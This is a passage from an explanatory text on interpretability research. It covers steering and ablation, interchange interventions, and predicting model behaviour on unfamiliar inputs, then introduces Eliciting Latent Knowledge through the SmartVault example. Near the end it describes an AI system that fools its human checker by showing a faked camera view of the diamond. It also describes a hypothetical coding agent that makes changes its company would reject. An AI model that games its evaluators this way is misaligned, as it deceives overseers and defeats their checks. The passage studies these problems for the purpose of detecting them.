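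A dictionary can assign a concept a different strength than the projection h · v does. Suppose the dictionary contains v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0), with no offset. The activation h = (2, 1) is exactly 1.25v + 1.25u, so the dictionary gives v's concept a strength of 1.25, while the projection of h onto v is 2.0. The extra 0.75 comes from u, which points partly the same way as v. If the dictionary has found the right directions, the projection overstates the concept's strength.

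It is harder to establish whether the dictionary has found the right directions. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people interpreted directions in BERT, an older language model, from the texts that activated them most. The meaning people gave to a direction changed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. People can also find plausible interpretations for directions chosen arbitrarily. In addition, the part of h that the sum does not reproduce might contain something the network needs. A well-named dictionary entry is therefore a hypothesis about a readable concept, and researchers have to intervene to learn whether the network uses that concept.

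### Removing a concept and adding more of it

The two simplest interventions are ablation by projection and steering, which adds an amount α of v. The table shows both for the activation h = (2, 1), with the same v as before.

| Operation | Calculation | Resulting activation | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Ablation, h − (h · v)v | (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
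| Steering, h + αv with α = 3 | (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 |

The later layers then compute from the altered activation. Suppose v stands for "this code is unsafe". The original reading of 2.0 is close to the safe-code average of 1.4, and steering moves it most of the way to the unsafe-code average of 6.4. If the payments agent now stops and warns the engineers, the later layers respond to the direction.

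Steering provides evidence about use, but it only shows that the agent would stop if its activation moved as far along v as steering moves it. The activation may never move that far when the agent writes unsafe code on its own. Ablation tests the ordinary case more directly. If the agent normally stops at unsafe code but carries on after the ablation, then stopping required something the ablation removed.

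The ablation may have removed more than the concept. In the two-direction dictionary above, v's concept contributed 1.25 to the activation, but ablation subtracted 2.0. In the dictionary's terms, the concept now has a strength of −0.75, a value the dictionary could never produce. A change in behaviour might come from this overshoot or from disturbing whatever u represents.

Zero may also be an odd value to choose. In the example, the average reading for safe code is 1.4, so a reading of 0 is unusual even for inputs without the concept. A researcher can set the reading to 1.4 instead, which changes (2, 1) to (1.64, 0.52) and disturbs the activation much less than setting it to 0.

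An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the concept along another direction or compute it again in a later layer. The engineers could then wrongly conclude that the agent ignores danger, when the researcher had blocked only one of the routes by which the concept affects its behaviour.

### Hundreds of concepts in one study

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the largest demonstration of steering so far in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. They extract directions with a multi-step algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine.

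1. Collect prompts with and without the concept. For "conspiracy theorist", according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers would use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others.
2. At each layer, fit a predictor that estimates the label from the activation. Unlike a linear probe, this predictor can bend.
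3. For each example i, compute the gradient gᵢ, a vector that records how the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes. Combine the gradients of all n examples into a matrix, M = (1/n) × the sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ.
4. Fit the predictor again, using M to give more weight to the directions that affected the prediction most, and repeat.
5. Take the top eigenvector of M. This is the direction v of length one for which the average of (gᵢ · v)² is largest, in other words the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive.

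Adding a multiple of this vector at each layer steers the model. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the team found and steered 512 concepts in five classes (fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas). Finding a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude because the method needs access to their activations.

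The study also used activations to detect harmful, toxic and untruthful text, measuring detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, detection from the best layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.850, while the same model scored 0.426 when asked. On truthful and untruthful answers, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.909 and 0.892. Plain linear regression, combined across layers, scored 0.825 and 0.906 on the same two tests. Much of the advantage therefore comes from access to the activations and not from the study's algorithm.

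The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues prompted models to restate a Python program and added a direction for JavaScript. GPT-4o graded the output from 1 to 5, and the Recursive Feature Machine scored highest. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, produced no valid translations. The researchers ran 15 of the programs that had earned a 5. Fourteen worked and passed at least five tests, and the last worked after they removed a stray curly brace.

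A classifier trained to tell English from Chinese found a direction in a model's activations that could also turn the model's English answers into Chinese ones. This is surprising because telling two languages apart and translating between them are different problems. English and Chinese use different characters, so a classifier can separate them without understanding either, and the direction it finds need not change the language of the model's answers. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the link between detection and steering as a fundamental open question.

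In one experiment, researchers steered a model between Isaac Newton and the American football player Cam Newton. When they asked whether Newton was born in America and steered towards Cam, the model answered that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. Steering with a direction found by linear regression produced a footballer called Dwayne "The Rock" Newton, who does not exist. When they asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments and steered towards Isaac, the model described "Cam Newton (1646-1727)", an English mathematician. The direction clearly affects which Newton the model describes. But the steered answers combine facts that the model would probably never put together on its own, so they are weak evidence about how it ordinarily decides whom a question is about.

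The researchers also tuned the strength of steering, and which layers to steer, for each method in this comparison, so success means that some strength worked. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed", which fits the evidence. Researchers have shown that a wide range of concepts can be read from models and that models can respond when those concepts are steered, but whether an unsteered model relies on them in a given task needs a separate test.

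### Activations the network never produces

Every intervention puts the network in a state that the experimenter chose. With α = 30 in the worked example, the activation would be 32, five times the average for inputs that contain the concept. The network may never have been in such a state during training, so its response might be weak evidence of what it normally does.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can produce unnatural activations even without large doses. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the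 circle, even though each number came from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps of this kind will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

The researchers then measured the effect in trained models. Three methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: shifting them along a difference of means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and swapping learned components between inputs. This happened even when the model behaved as the researchers expected.

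Some of this movement is harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, adding (1, −1) to them does not change what follows. Grant and colleagues call other cases "pernicious". An unnatural activation can trigger a pathway that is normally inactive and happens to produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. The experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism the network does not normally use. The unnatural activation can also change behaviour on inputs the experiment does not test, so the change goes unnoticed.

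Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim. Adding (1, −1) in the example leaves the sum unchanged, so it does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it would distort a claim about what each number contributes. Grant and colleagues propose that researchers searching for a component to swap add a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. They present the method as a first step.

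### Swapping a concept between inputs

In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on a *base* input and a *source* input, replaces part of the base activation with the matching part from the source, and lets the model finish. The source input determines the size of the change, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a number. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The swap can't find what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city, because it only tests what differs between them.

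To swap only the component along a direction v, the researcher computes

new h = h_base + (h_source · v − h_base · v)v

With (2, 1) as the base and (4, 5) as the source, the reading rises from 2.0 to 6.4 and the new activation is (4.64, 4.52). The component perpendicular to v keeps its base value.

The swap becomes a much stronger test when the researcher has written down an algorithm that the network might be following. The algorithm predicts what should happen after each swap, and the network either agrees or does not. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. Two neurons mix them:

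h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The proposed algorithm stores the first input, stores the second, and checks that both are true. Does h₁ store the first input?

In one case, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If h₁ stored the first input, copying the source's h₁ into the base run would give the network two true inputs, and it should output "true". The source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm therefore fails the test, at least if each neuron stores one input.

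But the neurons' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back before the swap, the first number is x₁. Copying it from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating that forward again gives neuron values of about 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum minus 1.8 is about 0.08, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network had been following the algorithm, with each stored value spread over both neurons.

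*Distributed Alignment Search* finds such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. The method starts with some rotation R, swaps the chosen dimensions between many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's answers with those the algorithm gives after the same swap. It then adjusts R to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network itself unchanged. In symbols,

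new h = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and D keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, which removes a slow manual search. They applied it to the language model Alpaca.

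A perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). This is the closest any of these methods comes to showing that a set of concepts is complete, but the score covers only the inputs, swaps and kind of answer that the researcher tested. More than one algorithm can also align with the same network, so a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

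#### An apparent concept that was two words

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that should output "true" if the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. At the first layer, the method reached 100% accuracy for this algorithm in the best configuration, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. For an algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give.

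They also tested a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A natural algorithm for this task first works out whether one word implies the other. Swapping the component for this relation also reached 100%, so the model seemed to have a concept of one word implying another.

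The researchers then used a second rotation to test whether that component could be split into the identities of the two words, and it could, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The apparent representation of the relation was therefore a pair of stored words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same kind of search for the first object's identity inside the component for "these objects are equal" reached only about 51% accuracy, so that network had computed the relation itself.

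The two kinds of component support different predictions about the payments agent. If the agent represents "this change is unsafe" directly, that representation might apply to unfamiliar code. The agent might instead store a few identifying details that later layers match to verdicts from training. Swaps between familiar programs could then succeed just as well, but the agent might have no verdict for a new kind of program.

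Interchange interventions are also limited because the researcher must know the concept's value for the source input to predict the outcome of a swap. For "is this code safe?", the source must be code whose safety somebody can judge. The best evidence that the agent uses the concept will therefore come from the checked cases, where rival concepts have the same value.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

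A rotation is a restrictive kind of map. If the network does not encode its concepts along straight directions, a rotation may miss them, so it is tempting to allow maps that bend. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what this costs. They prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions:

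- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Under these assumptions, the map can perform the computation that the experiment attributes to the network. Each activation identifies its input, so a map with full information can compute the algorithm's answer and move the network to an activation that gives that answer, even if the network contains nothing like the algorithm's variables.

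Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm tracks whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible map, it aligned perfectly with untrained, randomly initialised language models. In one model with 410 million parameters, the ability to do the task began to appear only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy from the start of training.

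Straight maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Geiger and colleagues had also found that rotations could not raise the accuracy on small untrained networks unless the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. So restricting the map helps, but the restriction assumes something about how networks store concepts, and an experiment that relies on that assumption cannot also prove it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits less well and a complicated one that fits better. Researchers who used probes had debated the same choice years earlier without settling it.

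An untrained network is a useful control for the same reason random labels are for a probe. If a method finds a concept in a network that has learned nothing, finding it in a trained network is not evidence that the network learned it. Another check is to test the method on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The map's accuracy was perfect on the familiar names but low on the new ones.

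## Predicting unseen behaviour from what happens inside

An explanation of a network can fit every input a researcher has tried and still fail on a new one, as the flexible maps did when the names changed. The engineers waiting on the payments change need an explanation that holds for cases nobody has checked. Two studies from 2025 found that a model's internals can be used to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but the studies seem to disagree about whether predictions should rely on parts of the network that the model uses.

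### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. A model could label every training string correctly using either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Every true string in training satisfied both rules, and every false string broke both.

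The two rules give different results for the string "))((". The counting rule makes it true because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule makes it false because, counting from the left, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at three of the four positions.

| Position | Bracket | Opened so far | Closed so far | Breaks the nesting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
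| 2 | ) | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | ( | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | No |

Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting. The models had one, two or three layers and differed in their random seeds and in *weight decay*, a training penalty that keeps parameters small. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between, especially among the three-layer models.

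Another 18 models unexpectedly called a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove mechanisms a network no longer needs. Several other single-layer models seemed to use the same shortcut for a time during training.

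This complicates the argument from rival concepts. The researchers had built the task around two rivals, but they found a third that had never shown in the models' familiar work. Someone who lists "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" as the payments agent's possible concepts may also have left out the one that shapes its behaviour.

### Attention patterns that forecast the rule

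To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions in the text, giving each position a weight. They recorded the weights at the marker that ends each string, where the model gives its verdict. In some heads, the weights cleanly separated the positions that break the nesting rule from those that do not. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

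Single-layer models had no such heads and never learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of those strings had such a head, so checking for one would miss the other 32%.

The heads may reveal only how a model was trained, which its developers already know. To check this, Li and colleagues fitted predictors on some models and tested them on others. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

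| Information used | Other models with the same mix of settings | Models with settings left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor of behaviour when the researchers had already seen what those settings produced. For a new combination of layers and weight decay, the settings were nearly useless, while the internals kept much of their predictive power. Frontier models usually have new training settings, so this is a reason to examine a model's internals even when its developers know its settings exactly.

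### When removing a head strengthens the rule

Some hierarchical heads seem to help carry out the nesting rule, but others interfere with it.

The heads come in two main kinds. Violation-detecting heads give more weight to positions that break the nesting rule, while sign-matching heads favour positions that match the last one in whether they break it. In "))((", only the first three brackets break the rule, so a violation-detecting head would favour those and a sign-matching head would favour the fourth. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

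Li and colleagues then flattened the attention patterns, making every head weight all earlier positions equally. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, while models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. They got the same result when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each head's pattern with its average. So a sign-matching head is good evidence that a model has learned nesting, even though the head's attention pattern makes the model worse at it.

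Li and colleagues found this contrast when they grouped heads by what they do on the *unfamiliar* strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When they instead grouped heads by behaviour on familiar strings, which is the information the forecast uses, ablation tended to reduce nesting in both groups. The study therefore shows that a predictive pattern can work against the behaviour it predicts, but not that the patterns behind the forecast generally do.

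Flattening the attention, a form of ablation, reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that left the payments agent's routine work unchanged would therefore be weak evidence about what the agent does when a rare failure comes up.

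The researchers repeated the forecast with 79 somewhat larger language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

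An attention pattern also predicted behaviour here. Of the models with a head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% mostly moved the right verb in unfamiliar ones, and 85% of the models that mostly moved the right verb had such a head. But removing these heads changed accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the models did not need them to follow the rule, and removing them did not strengthen it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

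### Forecasting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether its answer to a particular input would be correct. Features with a causal role in producing the answer predicted correctness most reliably once the inputs changed.

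They used five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not affect the answer. The table shows one of the two changes for each task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | New wording | 98% → 71% |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two limits | Typing errors | 96% → 80% |
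| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Japanese labels and example | 90% → 86% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | An extra option stating that A is correct | 65% → 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to avoid the subject of Harry Potter | New wording | 97% → 92% |

For each task, earlier research had proposed an algorithm that the model might follow. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to find the part of the activations that holds the algorithm's key variable, such as the country in RAVEL. They then used that part in two ways to judge a new answer.

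*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the model reached its answer by the usual route:

1. Collect familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. This is the *verified set*.
2. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the part of the activation that should hold the key variable.
3. Copy that part into the model's runs on k inputs from the verified set.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

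score = swaps that give the predicted answer / k

Suppose the model's output places an unfamiliar city in Peru. A researcher who doesn't know where the city is can still test the answer by copying its "country" component into ten familiar prompts about other cities. If nine of them now produce "Peru", the score is 0.9, and the model probably retrieved the country as it normally does. If only two do, something else produced the answer, and it is less likely to be right.

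The same feature limits the method. If the model has cleanly stored "Peru" for a city in Chile, the swaps will still produce "Peru" and the score will still be high. Counterfactual simulation can detect when the model's usual process fails, but it can miss an error that this process produces every time.

*Value probing* is cheaper, because it does not require repeated runs. The researcher trains a classifier on the verified set to tell from the component which value the variable has, then takes the probability of the likeliest value:

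score = the largest of P(value 1), P(value 2), …

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give a score of 0.90. A low score suggests that the activation lies between the known values or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence in its own words and with probes trained to predict correctness from other parts of the activations. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed tasks and improved the average by 13.84% over the earlier methods. When the names in the first task were Chinese, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence and 0.611 for value probing. Value probing was competitive only occasionally.

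On RAVEL, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the inputs became more unusual. Huang and colleagues gave the model two worked examples, both from one country, before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

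Some of the overall gain comes from the method and some from the location it is applied to. The fairest way to test the effect of location is to train the same kind of probe in two locations. On the reworded name task, a probe on the key variable scored 0.665 and one on the last token of the prompt scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, however, the key variable was at the last token, so those tasks provide little evidence on whether causal features are better than others.

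A causal role alone isn't enough to predict correctness, either. Some components in early layers passed the swap tests almost perfectly but still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these components easily whether or not its final answer is right. The component that holds a city's name might be an example, if the model reads the name correctly and then retrieves the wrong country.

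### How both results can hold

The studies predict different things and take their measurements at different times. Li and colleagues took theirs on familiar strings, so the oddities of unfamiliar strings could not affect them. Their prediction relies on a correlation, formed in training, between learning nesting and developing hierarchical heads. This correlation can hold even if the heads contribute nothing to the behaviour, just as red hair is correlated with painkiller tolerance though nobody thinks hair affects pain. The correlation becomes less reliable when training changes, and the head's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on models with new settings.

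Huang and colleagues measured the model's internal features on the unfamiliar input. A feature that only accompanied right answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the wording changes, which is less likely for a feature that produces the answer. So a feature that only accompanies right answers can be good enough for comparing models trained in similar ways, but a judgement about one model's answer to a new kind of input is safer if it rests on a feature the model uses.

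A developer with one frontier model would struggle to apply either method. Li and colleagues needed many models that behave alike on checked cases and differently on others. Their models had at most 153,000 parameters each, and training them took around 25 hours on a single graphics processor, but nobody can train a frontier model 270 times. The developer would also have to score every copy on the unfamiliar cases to learn which internal patterns go with good behaviour, which is impossible when the actions can't be checked. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

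Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, and the engineers could run it on the 40,000-line change itself, but it requires a verified account of how the model does the task. A partial account can be enough. On MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew how the model selects among lettered options but almost nothing about how it does abstract algebra, and counterfactual simulation beat confidence when they added the misleading option (0.810 against 0.770). It did slightly worse than confidence on ordinary MMLU questions. For a question like "is this change to the payments code safe?", there isn't even a partial account of how the model reaches its answer.

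*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) seeks signs that predict failure without first explaining its mechanism, much as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. The researchers trained many image classifiers and looked for measurements on familiar pictures that correlated with poor performance on new classes of object. One of the best predictors was a low *effective dimension*, meaning roughly that the activations for each class vary in few directions that matter for telling classes apart. They also tested 20 publicly available network designs, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original classes, but where the older weights had better geometric measurements, they did better on new classes.

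This is closer to a developer's position, since the researchers learned the marker on networks they trained themselves and applied it to networks that other people had made. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) also reports a good marker for image models. It measures whether each class of answer keeps its circuit, the small set of neurons and connections behind it, when the style of picture changes. Across 48 models on one benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the changed pictures, against 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations. The paper's guarantee that the ranking is right assumes that a model with better accuracy under change always has a higher circuit score. Experiments support this assumption, but the paper does not prove it.

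Markers like these rank models, so they could help a company choose between two versions of its payments agent. But the higher-ranked version might still be unfit for the job, and the company can't use a ranking to judge any single change to the code.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for estimating what training on a dataset would do to a model before the training happens. The method averages the activations that the dataset produces, injects that average while the model responds to test prompts, and measures how often unwanted behaviour appears. This is a form of steering, so the estimate depends on the assumption that real training would push the model in a similar way.

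### Finding weak spots from angles

Researchers can use a model's internals to decide what to check, rather than to predict the result. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the directions of separate concepts to look for combinations that a model is likely to get wrong.

Their idea builds on superposition, the storage of many concepts along overlapping directions. In theory a network can recover overlapping concepts exactly, because only a few are active at a time. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks recover them imperfectly, and that two active concepts are more likely to disturb each other when their directions are close. They measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the directions coincide. For a combination with n directions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the interference is

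the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × the sum over j ≠ i of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For example, three concepts might have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.6 for the first and second, 0.8 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. The second concept's cosines with the other two have the largest sum, 1.4, so the interference is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47. Before measuring the angles, the researchers subtract the average activation for each type of prompt, because otherwise the angles mostly reflect the format of the question.

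One of their tests uses two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could answer both steps separately, so a failure had to come from combining them. They took one activation from each single-step question and calculated the interference between the two. They then grouped the questions by interference and found that groups with more interference had lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.855 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model). They found similar relationships in models from two other families.

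In another test, the researchers predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages. They compared the activation for the English version of a question with a set of directions for the target language, without translating the question. The predictions beat the baseline for every language in the two Llama models. They failed for Chinese in a Qwen model, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and has nothing to combine.

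The correlation for groups of questions overstates the method's precision on single cases. Lu and colleagues also trained small networks on SCAN, an invented language of commands such as "jump twice". In three networks that had seen 4% of the commands, the correlation between interference and success on individual commands was only between −0.18 and −0.28. The method predicts success on a combination without running it, but the researchers used results from a sample of combinations to choose which layer to read.

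Still, a weak signal can be useful to people who can only check a little. The payments engineers might measure interference between many pairs of concepts, such as "currency conversion" and "retry after a lost connection", then spend their hundred hours on the code that involves both concepts in the pairs that interfere most. That would help them find honest mistakes, but not changes the agent made competently for reasons the company would reject, because interference doesn't cause those.

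### Prediction as a standard for interpretations

All this work uses forecasting to test whether researchers understand a model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want the field to use this test more widely. An interpretation could tell apart two models with the same benchmark score, but Lee and colleagues would trust it as an evaluation only if a targeted test could prove it wrong, it held up across repeated runs and small changes, and it predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

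Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model assigns gender by profession, or "male", in which case the model may be doing nothing wrong. Both readings fit every familiar sentence, so repeated tests on such sentences can't rule either out. A sentence about a female doctor could, because the two readings predict different activity in the neuron. An interpretation of a network can therefore fit all the familiar data and still be wrong about new cases, as can the network itself.

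Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and no family clearly passes on prediction. Probing clearly passes only on reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two standards. Attention patterns fail on all three. That rating looks too harsh, because attention patterns predicted the rule in bracket models trained with settings that were new to the predictor.

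Researchers disagree about how much a successful prediction proves. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view that a theory is good enough if it predicts what we can observe. A claim such as "this model represents nesting" is then acceptable if it predicts what the model does, even if no one can identify the mechanism. This view is reasonable for flagging risky models but less satisfactory for repairing them, since changing a by-product may do nothing, and removing a sign-matching head can shift behaviour in the opposite direction from the one its presence suggests.

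Scoring a prediction also requires knowing the right answer. For the payments change, the nearest substitute would be a set of old changes whose faults took months to surface and are now known. Researchers who had not seen the outcomes could examine the agent's activations as it redid the same jobs, write down which of its versions they expected to fail, and compare their predictions with the record. Accurate predictions would justify some trust in the method on the new change, but less trust the more the new code differs from anything in the old set.

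## Reporting the facts or imitating the human checker

The engineers could also ask the agent whether its new code will lose payments. The agent may well represent the answer, but they could not check its reply either. They could train it to answer truthfully about old changes whose faults are now known, and hope that it stays truthful about new ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it might not. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model works out and uses but does not put in its output.

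### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has more sensors and moving parts than a person could operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the current camera view and a sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People mark the predicted videos in which the diamond looks safe, and a second model learns to imitate their marks. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos the second model would mark as looking safe.

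People cannot follow the more complicated action sequences. One might stop a thief in a way that nobody would have thought of. Another might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. Both would get the same score because the video looks the same. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on owners endlessly adding sensors while the system searches for ways around them.

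To predict the video correctly after such a theft, the predictor has to take the false picture into account. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is truthful, people can reject any plan that gets the answer "no", even if they don't know how the theft would work.

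The reporter is trained on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people label only the answers they are confident about. Afterwards, the reporter must answer the same questions about plans that people cannot follow.

### Two ways to get every label right

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human labellers both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

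P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The predictor fixes the nodes for the current video and the actions, calculates from them how likely each value of the other nodes is, and outputs the next video. A person fixes the nodes for both videos and the actions, then infers the rest, including where the diamond is.

Both nets contain the videos and the actions, but they may have nothing else in common. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

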